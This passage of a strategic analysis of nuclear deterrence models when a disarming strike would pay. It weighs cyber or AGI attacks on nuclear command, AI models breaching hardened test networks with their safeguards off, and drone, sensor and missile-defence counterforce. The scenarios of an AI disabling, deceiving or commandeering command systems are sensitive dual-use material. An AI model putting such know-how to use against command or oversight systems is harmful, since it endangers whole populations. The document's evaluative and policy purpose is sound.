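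Let *q* be the probability that the victim chooses nuclear retaliation. Suppose a gas attack would gain the attacker 20, a fifth of what a disarming strike would. Mounting the attack subtracts 10, and nuclear retaliation would still subtract 1,000. The expected payoff is 20 − 10 − 1,000*q*, which is positive only if *q* is below 1 per cent. If the gain were 100, the payoff would be positive at any *q* below 9 per cent. Retaliation this destructive can deter even when it is rather unlikely, and any conventional retaliation makes the attack even less attractive.

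People usually cite the 1991 Gulf War as proof that nuclear threats deter chemical and biological attacks, but Sagan (2000), in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, found the evidence inconclusive. Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and did not use them against the American-led coalition. James Baker, the US secretary of state, believed that Iraq held back because the Americans had left open whether they would reply with nuclear weapons, a policy he called "calculated ambiguity".

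President George H. W. Bush had ruled out nuclear retaliation at a meeting in December 1990, but he left the matter vague in public. On 9 January 1991 he warned Saddam Hussein in a letter that Iraq would pay "a terrible price" for using chemical or biological weapons, and Secretary of State James Baker deliberately gave the Iraqi foreign minister the impression that the United States might reply with nuclear weapons. Baker also said, much more plainly, that the United States would remove the Iraqi government if Iraq used such weapons.

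After the war, the former head of Iraqi military intelligence said that Saddam had expected nuclear retaliation and had held back because of it. Sagan gives three reasons for caution about such accounts:

- Iraq could win sympathy abroad by presenting itself as the victim of nuclear threats.
- Saddam would have looked better to his own commanders if he seemed to be saving Iraqis from a nuclear attack, and not his own position.
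- Bush's letter gave the same warning against terrorism and against destroying Kuwait's oil installations, and Iraq did both.

The last of these is the most telling, because if the letter deterred Saddam from using gas, it is hard to see why it did not also deter him from burning the oil fields. He may have thought the Americans cared much more about gas, or never have believed the nuclear threat.

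Sagan nevertheless thinks nuclear threats can deter chemical and biological attacks, but he objects to what makes them work. A president who threatens nuclear retaliation and then does nothing after an attack loses credibility at home and abroad. The opponent knows this and takes the threat more seriously. But if the opponent attacks anyway, the president is under pressure to carry out a threat he may never have meant. Sagan calls this the "commitment trap".

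Invented numbers can illustrate the trap. Suppose that without a threat there is a 20 per cent chance of a gas attack and a 10 per cent chance that the president would answer one with nuclear weapons. The overall chance of nuclear use is then 2 per cent. If a threat halves the chance of an attack to 10 per cent but raises the chance of a nuclear reply from 10 to 50 per cent, the overall chance of nuclear use rises to 5 per cent.

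Sagan has no example of a president using nuclear weapons because of an earlier threat, so he relies on the Cuban missile crisis as evidence of this pressure. In September 1962 John F. Kennedy gave the Soviet Union a rather vague warning against putting offensive missiles in Cuba. When the missiles turned up in October, he felt bound to act. "Last month I should have said that we don't care," he told his advisers. The example shows that a vague warning can limit a president's choices, though Kennedy first responded with a naval blockade, which was far short of nuclear war.

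The 1991 bluff also made later bluffs harder, because Bush and Baker revealed in their memoirs that they had never intended to use nuclear weapons. Sagan expects future presidents to make their threats more explicit to be believed. He recommends that the United States instead promise prompt and devastating conventional retaliation.

Doubt about whether a president would retaliate with nuclear weapons makes a chemical attack more tempting, but an attacker who wrongly expects restraint still faces the victim's complete nuclear arsenal. After an AI attack shuts down the victim's command system, the president's willingness to retaliate matters only if someone restores the link to the nuclear forces.

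### Victims without another arsenal

The victim of a chemical attack can retaliate only if it has the means. In the Iran-Iraq War of 1980 to 1988, Iraq used gas on Iranian soldiers, first to stop massed infantry assaults and later to open the way for its own attacks. Some Iranian units didn't even have enough rifles. In the Syrian civil war, Bashar al-Assad's government used chemical weapons mostly against civilians in besieged towns, who had no protection and couldn't retaliate. Devereaux thinks Assad gambled that foreign outrage would leave him no more isolated than he already was.

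Either the lack of a threat of retaliation or the military usefulness of gas could explain its use in both wars. The victims could not hit back with anything comparable, but they were also poorly equipped, which made gas more effective against them. Devereaux also stresses that the attackers were weak. Their armies could not fight a modern war of movement, and Assad's had few modern bombs, so they gained more from gas than a stronger army would have. These attacks are therefore what one would expect if fear of retaliation restrained other governments, but they don't prove that it did.

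When an attacker has little to fear from its victims' retaliation, it has no need to disarm them, so the contrast between gas and an attack on command and control largely disappears.

### Germs without a known sender

A nuclear-armed victim whose weapons and command system still work may also be unable to retaliate because it doesn't know who attacked. Biberman argues that attacks with genetically engineered germs could be nearly impossible to deter for this reason. An outbreak might go unnoticed at first, doctors might mistake it for a natural disease, and investigators might never trace it to a government.

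Suppose the victim would certainly retaliate if it identified the attacker, but has only a 5 per cent chance of identifying it. The attacker's expected loss from retaliation is then 50 instead of 1,000. If the attacker gains 100 from the attack and loses 10 in carrying it out, its expected net gain is 40. Anonymity can therefore make an attack worthwhile even though *p* is close to zero.

The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 show how hard it can be to trace an attack. That December, weeks after the letters, Wampler reported that the powder closely resembled material from the old American weapons programme and might have come from it, but scientists had not yet ruled out a foreign source. A government that had retaliated at once could have struck an uninvolved country.

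An anonymous attacker gives up much of what a disarming strike would gain, because it cannot demand territory or tribute without revealing who it is. It also has to trust that nobody will ever trace the attack, since the victim will still have the weapons to retaliate years later. If the germs are contagious, they may spread to the attacker's own people. Cross and Carus think COVID-19 made governments still warier of releasing something they could not control, and expect secret use to be mostly small in scale, such as assassination, sabotage, or attacks on crops and livestock.

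Biberman believes that AI and gene editing are removing the obstacles that once made germ weapons impractical. Cross and Carus replied in October 2025 that the number of suspected state programmes is at a historical low despite rapid progress in biology. They think governments are put off by the weapons' limited military use and the widespread condemnation of them, and that the new science has not much changed either. If Biberman is right, large anonymous attacks could become harder to deter, which would be a serious danger in itself. But the victim could still retaliate once it knew who was responsible, unless the germs also incapacitated the people who give and carry out launch orders.

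### Poison used against a leadership

Germs and toxins could also be used against command and control. From 1952 to 1970, the US Central Intelligence Agency worked with the army's biological laboratory on agents for assassinating foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro. Cross and Carus find that biological assassinations have always involved toxins, and they know of only one case in which anyone considered using an infectious agent.

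Killing one leader does not necessarily stop a nuclear-armed state from ordering retaliation, because the state can name successors and keep them in different places. An attacker would have to reach all of them before any could give an order. If it somehow did, it would affect retaliation in the same way as a successful cyberattack on the command system.

### Why giving up gas and germs was affordable

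A government loses little by giving up a weapon if its other weapons still deter opponents from using it. Cross and Carus note that France, Britain and the United States abandoned biological weapons and relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence. Biological weapons were a poor deterrent anyway, because a threat works only if the opponent knows about it, and governments kept their programmes secret. The United States took much longer to eliminate its chemical weapons and destroyed the last of them in July 2023. In *Good News on Chemical Weapons*, Erath (2023) argues that the United States has other ways to deter North Korea, which still has a chemical arsenal.

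The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but secretly kept a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. American intelligence grossly underestimated the programme. Even this deception gave the Soviet Union no way to escape American nuclear retaliation, because biological weapons could not disarm the United States.

Countries without nuclear weapons have fewer ways to retaliate. In 1995 the United States repeated a promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, except those that attack alongside a nuclear power. The arms control lawyer George Bunn, whom Sagan quotes, asked how weaker countries closer to likely chemical attackers could do without nuclear weapons if the strongest conventional power in the world said it needed them to deter chemical attacks. The threat of nuclear retaliation makes it easier for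 the United States to give up chemical weapons, but it may also give other states a reason to want nuclear weapons.

If a rival might secretly keep the capability to disable command and control, renouncing it would be much more dangerous than renouncing gas, because the rival could use it to remove the forces that were supposed to punish cheating. Lamberth and Scharre find that fear of retaliation in kind was very important to earlier agreements, but that fear would help little if the first violation left the victim unable to retaliate. Keeping a similar capability would not solve the problem, since a state that can disarm its opponent may still be vulnerable to a disarming strike.

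The history of arms control offers some encouragement, because governments have also limited weapons they considered valuable. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union restricted defences that might have stopped a retaliatory strike. Each had reason to fear the other's defences, and each could check on the other with its own intelligence, without inspectors. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Satellites can photograph the large radars and launchers that a missile defence needs, but a program for attacking command systems could be hidden on an ordinary computer.

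## Judging whether a cyberattack could stop the order to retaliate

A program for attacking nuclear command would have to defeat people and procedures as well as computers. Before a retaliatory launch, people monitoring satellites and radars detect the attack and work out what it is. Someone with authority decides how to respond. Staff authenticate the order by attaching proof that it comes from a person entitled to give it. Communications links transmit it to the forces, whose crews check the proof and carry out the order.

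In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes two rules that the American system must satisfy. Positive control means that the forces can always use the weapons exactly as the president orders. Negative control means that nobody can ever use them without the president's authorisation. The rules conflict because an extra check makes a forged order less likely to succeed but also adds a point where a genuine order could fail.

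A second strike can do without early detection more easily than any other step, because a government whose submarines can wait to launch will learn of the attack from the explosions.

### Disabling, deceiving and taking over

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon considers an AGI that infiltrates another country's nuclear command system "to disable, destroy, or commandeer it". An attack could also deceive the people who run the system. These outcomes affect retaliation differently and would have to last for different lengths of time to prevent it.

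In the petrol station example, the owner was away and the telephone line was down, so the clerk couldn't match a price cut. The rival could get the same result by convincing the owner that nobody had cut prices, or by ringing the clerk and imitating the owner. The dead line helps the rival until an engineer repairs it, the false report until a customer mentions the price across the road, and the imitation until the real owner rings.

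| Outcome | Effect on retaliation | How long it must last |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling | Leaders want to retaliate, but the order does not reach the forces | Until the attacker has destroyed the weapons or removed the government |
| Deceiving | Leaders or crews could act, but wrongly believe they should not | Until the warheads land, if the victim relies on firing before then; otherwise as long as disabling |
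| Taking over | Forces obey the attacker's orders instead of their own leaders' | As long as disabling |

Disabling a command system leaves the weapons intact, which weakens the earlier case for attacking command. A strike with a 0.95 chance of disabling one shared command system had an expected payoff of 35, but that calculation assumed that silencing that system was enough. The attacker has to silence every channel, keep them all silent, and use the time to destroy the weapons or remove the government. If each step has a 0.95 chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance of all three is about 0.857 and the expected payoff is −67.

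Suppose instead that everything else in the attack is certain to work, but that the victim has a 1 per cent chance each hour of restoring at least one channel. The chance that every channel stays down falls below the 0.918 threshold after about eight and a half hours, and is about 0.79 after a day and 0.18 after a week. If the hourly chance of repair is 10 per cent, it falls below the threshold in less than 50 minutes.

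Blocking the order to retaliate could help an attacker even if the block is brief. An attacker that has to destroy every weapon before the victim's leaders can give an order may have only minutes. If no order can get through for a day, the attacker can look for the launchers it missed and strike again. An attack on command and control is therefore much more dangerous when the attacker also has a good way of finding the weapons.

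A deception that hides incoming missiles needs to last only about half an hour, the flight time of a missile from another continent. But like blinding the satellites, it would leave the victim able to retaliate with any weapons that survived. To prevent any retaliation, the attacker would have to keep deceiving the victim after the strike, for instance about who was responsible. Hiding who was responsible would be much harder than hiding the source of an epidemic, because very few countries could destroy hundreds of missile silos.

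Deception can also backfire. Leaders who no longer trust their warning systems might mistake an ordinary fault for the start of an attack and launch the weapons that the attacker hoped to keep them from using.

Taking over is the most ambitious of the three, because negative control exists to prevent it. A false order would have to pass every check the crews make, but they are trained not to fire when in doubt, so an attacker might stop them just by making them doubt a genuine order. Under strict negative control, it is therefore probably easier to keep the forces from firing than to make them obey a false order. The most useful false order would tell them to stand down, and it would work until a real commander reached them by another route.

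### What AI models have done to computer networks

In written testimony to the US Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND said that "a decisive wonder weapon" might suddenly emerge from AGI. His example was a capability so good at exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's cyberdefences that it would allow "a splendid first cyber strike that completely disables a retaliatory cyber strike" (The Washington Times, 2025).

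Mitre used "splendid first strike" to describe an attack that prevents cyber retaliation, though strategists also use the term for a disarming nuclear strike. He was not predicting the end of nuclear deterrence. A country that could no longer hack its attacker would still have its missiles, and *p* would stay close to zero unless the same attack also stopped its nuclear command from sending orders.

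Mitre asked the senators to imagine an AI laboratory announcing a model that could do the work of a million top programmers. The 2026 evidence covers much smaller efforts, mostly single models attacking practice networks, but the results improved very quickly.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. A later version completed the same 32-step exercise in 6 of 10 attempts. According to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, it also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had managed.

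The institute then built a much harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The work took five months, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Earlier ranges had contained a weak path for the models to find, but Zero Energy had none, so a model could succeed only by finding weaknesses the builders had not meant to leave. In December the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave the results for three OpenAI models. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported the times and costs.

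| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

One run took GPT-6.2 Astra 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his staff had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The two successful models formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen a model do this on its earlier ranges.

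The test conditions helped the models in several ways. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them:

- The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- Automated security software was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding to them.
- One of the standard Windows protections was off, and the software lacked recent updates.
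- A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended.

The network was also small, with no real users and none of the old equipment that builds up in a working organisation. These differences could have made it easier or harder to attack than a real network. The institute thinks that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

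An attacker facing nuclear retaliation would need more evidence than twelve successes in twelve runs. A model that succeeded only 78 per cent of the time would get through all twelve runs without a failure about once in twenty such series. To be equally confident that the success rate was above 0.918, the institute would need to see 36 successes without a failure. For the threshold of 0.991, which applies if retaliation is ten times as damaging, it would need about 335. Either result would hold only for that one network.

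A different set of tests, on real software and hardware, produced more failures. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that the model solved 63 per cent of the challenges rated easy, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14, 15 and 17 per cent. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". The ratings are only a rough guide to difficulty, since GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, but a model that fails most of the hard challenges is far less reliable than a disarming strike requires.

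### Weak cryptography and genuine orders

An attacker could target the cryptography used to prove that an order is genuine. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government, and they are keeping their methods secret. They said the findings were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics.

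The companies named no algorithms and did not mention nuclear systems. Three days earlier, though, the National Security Agency had urged the operators of national security systems to move faster to the newer standards (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Under American law, these systems include those used to command military forces. That is a reason to check whether any part of nuclear command relies on the weak mathematics, but it is not evidence that any part does.

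Even if some part of the command system used breakable cryptography, the consequences would depend on what the attacker could do with the flaw. An attacker who could only read messages might learn that the victim had ordered retaliation, but the order would still arrive. One who could forge digital signatures might send a false order or make crews distrust a real one. Blocking the order's transmission would take a separate capability, and an attacker who had it might not need to break the code.

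A discovery in mathematics would not help an attacker guess random codes kept on paper. If two officers hold matching lists of random eight-digit codes and use each code once, an attacker who has not seen the lists has a one in 100 million chance of guessing the next one. The attacker would have to steal or copy a list, and the officers can replace the lists if they find out.

The announcement does show that a method of protection can fail without warning after years of trust. The discoverers told the government, but a hostile state that found the same flaw would keep quiet and wait for a chance to use it. The National Security Agency also wants operators to be able to replace their cryptography quickly, which would help no matter which algorithm failed next.

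### Fearon's reply

Fearon argues that no plausible AI could give an attacker high confidence in a disarming strike. His first point about command systems is that they can be isolated. He notes that nuclear systems must already be air-gapped (disconnected from outside networks) to a significant degree. If AI makes the threat worse, governments can isolate them more rigorously.

A command system cannot be completely isolated, because it has to transmit orders. Fearon accepts that large parts of it depend on electronic communications, and some on encrypted radio. He proposes protecting those links with strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes, and says he would be surprised if there were no clever way to make them impenetrable. This is an expert's guess, made in 2025, before AI models began breaking into hardened networks on their own. Printed codes also protect only against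 forged orders, so an attacker could still block a genuine one.

Fearon's second argument does not depend on how good AI becomes at hacking. He says the loss of communications would be "temporary", so an attacker who wanted to remove the nuclear threat would also have to destroy the weapons physically or overthrow the government. Damage to the weapons themselves would probably be temporary too, though he thinks repairs could take a long time.

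His example of such damage is Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. It supports both sides of the argument. The program got in even though the plant had no connection to the internet, but the damage did not last, because Iran replaced the centrifuges and went on enriching uranium.

A "temporary" loss of contact could last anywhere from an hour to several months. If the attacker already knows where most of the weapons are, an hour may be enough to destroy them. If the victim has submarines that the attacker cannot find, the outage might have to last until they return to port. The attacker might also try to force a surrender during the outage, but a government that expects to restore contact within days has good reason to refuse. Fearon's argument is therefore stronger for countries with well-hidden forces than for those with small arsenals at known sites.

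He admits that he knows of no defence against an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders or the people who run its command system. He adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in such a world. That is a fair reply to near-universal mind control, but he does not address a milder danger. Spies have bribed and blackmailed officials for centuries, and AI could make them better at it without giving anyone control over a whole government. Requiring two people to agree would limit what one corrupt official could do, but would not remove the danger.

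Fearon also objects to how people argue about these threats. If one side of the debate may assume AI has any ability that the laws of physics allow, it can answer every proposed defence, and the discussion can't reach a conclusion. This is a good reason to ask what present systems have done and under what conditions, though not to assume that AI won't become more capable.

Cyberattacks could make war less likely. An armed force that knows others may have penetrated its systems cannot be sure that its own complicated operations will work, and it may not know whether an enemy or an ordinary fault caused a failure. Fearon thinks that if both sides have this worry, both have more reason not to attack. If only one side has AI good enough to clear its own systems of intruders and disable the other side's systems, the effect could favour the attacker, at least for a while. He does not know whether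 that is realistic, or whether an attacker could do it without the victim noticing beforehand.

### From a company network to nuclear command

The models started with a connection to the simulated company's network. Against an isolated nuclear command system, gaining any access may be the hardest part of the attack, and Zero Energy provides no evidence about that step.

The models also had to reach only one goal on one network, and they did not have to reach it at a particular moment. An attacker who wants to prevent retaliation has to silence every channel that could carry the order, at nearly the same time. If the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of silencing each of ten independent channels, the chance of silencing all ten would be only about 90 per cent, which is below the threshold of 91.8 per cent. A flaw common to all the channels would raise the chance of silencing them all.

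A model that failed on the range lost only time and a few hundred dollars, and nobody was watching it. A government that found an intruder in its nuclear command system could close the gap, switch to other channels or put its forces on alert. Early failures would therefore reduce the attacker's later chances. Staff can also improvise. If the normal links fail, an officer can try a radio, an aircraft or a messenger, an option the attacker may not have known about.

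Old or unusual equipment has some protection because few outsiders understand it, but the models' ability to investigate unfamiliar defences on their own weakens that protection. A typical success cost $168, so an attacker could afford thousands of attempts against the less guarded organisations that supply and maintain military systems.

The American system is also becoming more like an ordinary computer network. Hays explains that the armed forces are only now replacing its many analogue parts with digital equipment. The new equipment should be faster and more resilient, but it is vulnerable to cyberattack in new ways and raises new worries about suppliers. Several organisations share responsibility for the work. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions, while keeping a human involved in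 every action critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. This prevents a machine from ordering a launch, but the human could still act on false information.

A more informative test would use a copy of an isolated command system with several independent channels, printed codes and trained staff free to improvise. Defenders would search for the intruder with their own AI tools, since advances in finding weaknesses help them too. The attacking model would succeed only if it blocked every channel at a chosen moment and kept them all blocked for a set number of hours. The most useful results would be the share of trials in which no order got through and the time defenders took to restore the first link.

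Governments could run such tests but would have strong reasons to keep the results secret, so outsiders may have to rely on weaker signs. Success against a range with active defenders would make an attack on nuclear command somewhat more plausible, and success against an isolated system would make it much more plausible. If defenders using the same models regularly restored contact within minutes, even an attacker with excellent hacking tools would have little time to destroy the weapons.

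## Judging whether drones, sensors and missile defences could remove the weapons themselves

An attacker that blocks the order to retaliate still has to destroy the weapons before the victim restores contact. Parked bombers are easy to find and damage. Missile silos are easy to find but hard to damage, and mobile launchers are the reverse. Submarines at sea are the hardest to find.

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale describes how cheaper satellites and interceptors could make a disarming strike practical. His argument relies mostly on known technologies, and he thinks a state with a large lead in AI could build what it needed in two to five years.

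The attack would have to succeed against almost every weapon. Suppose ten submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 0.95 chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is about 0.60. To reach the 0.918 threshold, the attacker would need a chance of about 0.991 against each submarine. If only three were at sea, a 0.95 chance against each would give the attacker a chance of about 0.86 of destroying all three. A government can therefore make the attacker's task much harder by sending more submarines out.

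### Bombers and Ukraine's drone attack

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russia's strategic bombers at their bases. Ukraine launched 117 drones from containers placed near four airfields, according to RBC-Ukraine. Ukraine's security service claimed to have damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft, and President Zelenskyy said half of them were beyond repair. National Security Journal reported that the security service put the damage at 34 per cent of Russia's strategic cruise missile carriers. Russia admitted only to fires at bases in two regions.

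Outside estimates were lower than Ukraine's. US officials told Reuters that about 20 aircraft had been hit and 10 or 11 destroyed, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed*. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reports that analysts counted 15 destroyed aircraft in satellite images and up to 23 in drone footage. By these estimates, Ukraine used five to twelve drones per aircraft destroyed.

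The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* cites a rough estimate that Russia had 52 Tu-95MS bombers, the main type, just before the attack. It found no evidence that Ukraine had destroyed any Tu-160s, the other type. Satellite photographs in CBS News' *Aftermath of Ukraine drone strike on Russian bombers seen in satellite photos* (2025) show debris, burn scars and some intact aircraft at two of the bases. Even if Ukraine's highest figure is right, about two-thirds of the cruise missile carriers escaped. The attack did not damage Russia's silos, mobile launchers or submarines.

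Parked aircraft are the easiest targets for drones. They sit in the open for hours or days at bases that satellites can photograph, and a small explosive can set one on fire. Ukraine could also choose when to attack. A bomber force on alert is a harder target, because crews can take off on warning. For part of the Cold War, the United States kept some of its nuclear bombers in the air at all times.

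To destroy a bomber force, drones would have to reach every base before the bombers could take off, and other weapons would have to shoot down any already flying. AI guidance could let an attacker use thousands of drones without a pilot for each, but it would not help a drone catch a bomber in flight.

### Silos

Drones that can destroy a bomber cannot destroy a hardened missile silo. Pimpale says that destroying a silo takes almost a direct hit, preferably with a nuclear weapon. Better sensors would help an attacker little, because silo locations are already known.

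The number of silos makes it hard to destroy them all. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, count 320 silos in China's three large new fields. If every one held a missile, an attacker would need about a 99.97 per cent chance of destroying each silo to have a 91.8 per cent chance of destroying them all. Pimpale cites a 2006 calculation by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that an American strike on Russia's fixed nuclear sites would take 2,890 warheads. More accurate missiles would reduce that number, and Pimpale expects AI to improve accuracy because much of the work is in software.

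The attacker also has to hit the silos before the missiles launch, and silo missiles can launch faster than any other nuclear weapon. American officials have historically preferred to wait for a nuclear explosion before launching them, while Russia and China appear to be moving towards launching on warning. An attacker could not be sure that any of the three countries would wait.

### Mobile launchers

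In peacetime, Russia and China keep their missile trucks in known garrisons, where they are about as exposed as parked bombers. In a crisis the trucks scatter, and an attacker has to find each one and track it until a weapon arrives.

Radar satellites can see trucks through cloud and at night. Pimpale writes that such satellites now pass over a given area about once every 30 minutes. A truck carrying a missile launcher at 60 kilometres an hour could travel up to 30 kilometres between passes, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres, though roads and terrain would narrow the search. With one minute between passes, the area would be about 3 square kilometres. The United States plans to launch the first satellites of a network for continuous tracking in 2028. AI software would have to pick out the launchers from ordinary traffic and keep track of all of them.

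Pimpale considers this the most achievable part of a disarming strike, but he accepts that a defender could respond within months by covering remote roads with metal mesh to block radar and cloth to block cameras. Mountains already hide some patrol routes. He argues that a force confined to covered roads loses the low cost and freedom of movement that made it attractive. Even if he is right, the more expensive launchers could still retaliate.

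Aerial drones could search under covers and in valleys that satellites cannot see into. But most are slow, and they would first have to get past Russian or Chinese air defences. If the defender detected even one drone before the attack, it would have warning.

### Submarines

Submarines used to be more vulnerable. Pimpale quotes an American admiral who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s and said his staff knew exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were. Submarines have since become much quieter, and Pimpale believes that no country today could find all of another country's submarines.

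Every known way of finding submarines has limits. The noise of the sea masks a quiet submarine. A submarine's magnetic signal fades with the cube of distance, so at twice the range it is an eighth as strong. Laser sensors on satellites cannot detect submarines through cloud or ice, or much deeper than 200 metres. Radar detects a wake best when the submarine is moving fast or is near the surface.

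To find submarines, an attacker would have to combine data from several kinds of sensor over huge areas of ocean. AI could help most with combining the data, which is largely a software problem. Underwater drones might then follow each submarine, but small drones have trouble carrying enough power for long pursuits, and a crew that noticed a drone would know that somebody was preparing for an attack. Pimpale thinks a state with a big enough AI lead could build the whole system in two to four years. He also cites a 2025 study by Stefanick, which concludes that new technology will help submarines more than their hunters over the next 20 years, but he replies that this may not hold if only one side has the best AI.

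### Decoys and the limits of computing

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that AI will not make a disarming strike possible. To find hidden weapons, an attacker has to merge readings from many sensors into one picture. Geist argues that this task can be too complex for any computer, perhaps even a quantum computer, and that a defender can make it harder with decoys and other deceptions. Fearon summarises the argument in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues.

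Working out which satellite records show the same truck quickly becomes difficult. If three satellites each record the same 20 trucks, there are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match the records. A computer doesn't have to try them all, but for three or more sets of records, nobody knows a method that is both fast and always right.

Even if finding launchers is computationally intractable in the worst case, an attacker could manage with a method that is right often enough, and software regularly finds good answers to such problems. Missing information is a more lasting obstacle. If nine decoys look, move and give off heat exactly as the one real launcher does, no computer can have more than a one-in-ten chance of picking the real one.

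The attacker could still destroy all ten. Decoys would then protect the launcher only by using up the attacker's weapons, and an attacker with automated factories might have plenty. The dispute between Geist and Pimpale therefore depends partly on whether a convincing decoy costs less than the sensors and weapons needed to counter it. Pimpale points out that decoys also need crews and upkeep. But an inflatable launcher that fools a satellite for one day may be enough, and the attacker would not know how many others it had failed to notice.

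### Intercepting what survives

Missile defence could intercept weapons that the attacker failed to destroy, but it would have to be extremely reliable. If 20 warheads survive, a tenth of what one submarine can carry, and the defence has a 0.95 chance of stopping each, the chance that none arrives is only about 0.36.

A better defence would make the first strike much easier. In the earlier example, the attacker has a 0.95 chance of destroying each of ten submarines. If any survivor fires 20 warheads and the defence has a 0.99 chance of stopping each one, it stops all 20 about 82 per cent of the time. The attacker then escapes retaliation from any one submarine with a probability of 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.82), or about 0.991. For all ten, the probability is about 0.91, compared with 0.60 without a defence. If the defence has a 0.95 chance of stopping each warhead, the probability for all ten is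 only about 0.72.

Present defences are far from this standard. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) examined whether the United States could stop a small attack by North Korea, a much easier opponent than Russia or China. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors, built to hit warheads in space. They have hit their targets in only 11 of 20 tests, even though the testers chose favourable conditions and used decoys that were much brighter or dimmer than the warhead.

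If each interceptor had a 55 per cent chance of stopping a warhead, the United States would have to fire seven at each of 20 warheads, 140 in all, to have about a 93 per cent chance of stopping every one. If each warhead travelled with nine convincing decoys, the United States would need 1,400 interceptors. At the present price of about $70 million each, these would cost $98 billion. Pimpale thinks AI could bring the price down to about $3 million each, which would cut the total to $4.2 billion. The calculation assumes that no shared design fault makes all seven interceptors miss the same warhead.

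Interceptors in orbit could avoid the decoy problem by hitting a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases any decoys. But they would have only a few minutes to reach it, and at any moment most would be over the wrong part of the Earth. The American Physical Society calculated how many interceptors the United States would need in orbit to have one in range of each North Korean missile.

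| Missiles fired together | Time allowed for a decision to fire | Interceptors needed against the slower-burning Hwasong-15 | Interceptors needed against the faster-burning Hwasong-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 400 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 30 seconds | 500 | 3,600 |
| 10 | None | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 10 | 30 seconds | 5,500 | 36,000 |

These numbers are for a defence in which every interceptor works and Alaska and some northern cities are left unprotected. Stein and colleagues used a different model and also found that the number of interceptors needed rises steeply as the time available shrinks. They estimate that the United States would need at least several thousand interceptors against China's silos under the most favourable assumptions, and tens of thousands under less favourable ones.

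### Whether interceptors could become cheaper than missiles

The cost-exchange ratio compares what one side spends on an extra weapon with what the other must spend to neutralise it. The American Physical Society estimates this ratio at about 1,000 to 1 against the defence for interceptors in orbit. North Korea could add a missile to a salvo for about $20 million, and the United States would have to spend about $20 billion to stop it.

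Pimpale believes AI could make interceptors cheaper than missiles. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the defence loses the race. It would win if AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the opponent's missiles still cost $1 million.

The example works only if the defence needs one interceptor, or at most a few, for each missile. By the American Physical Society's figures, a defence in orbit needs 1,600 more interceptors for each extra Hwasong-18 in a salvo, even if it fires without taking any time to decide. Pimpale forecasts that 100,000 interceptors would cost about $20 billion to build and launch, or $200,000 each. At that price, 1,600 interceptors cost $320 million. That is 16 times the American Physical Society's price for a missile and 320 times Pimpale's, so the cost ratio favours the side with the missiles even on his assumptions.

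Pimpale also argues that the defence would face only the few missiles left after a first strike. A rich state could then afford a bad cost ratio, since $20 billion is a small part of an American defence budget of more than $800 billion. He admits that a surviving submarine is the worst case, because it fires many missiles from one place, but he thinks 100,000 interceptors could be enough.

The weak point is Pimpale's price of $20 billion. Stein and colleagues use $1.3 million per interceptor, which they consider the extreme low end, and a launch price of about $4,200 per kilogram. At those prices, 100,000 one-tonne interceptors, the weight Pimpale assumes, would cost about $550 billion. Satellites in such low orbits last only about five years, so replacing them would cost another $110 billion a year. For the total to fall to $20 billion, each interceptor would have to cost $100,000 and launches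 $100 per kilogram. Reusable rockets might reach that launch price without any help from AI. Pimpale is unsure how far AI would speed up mass production, which depends on practical knowledge that factories rarely write down.

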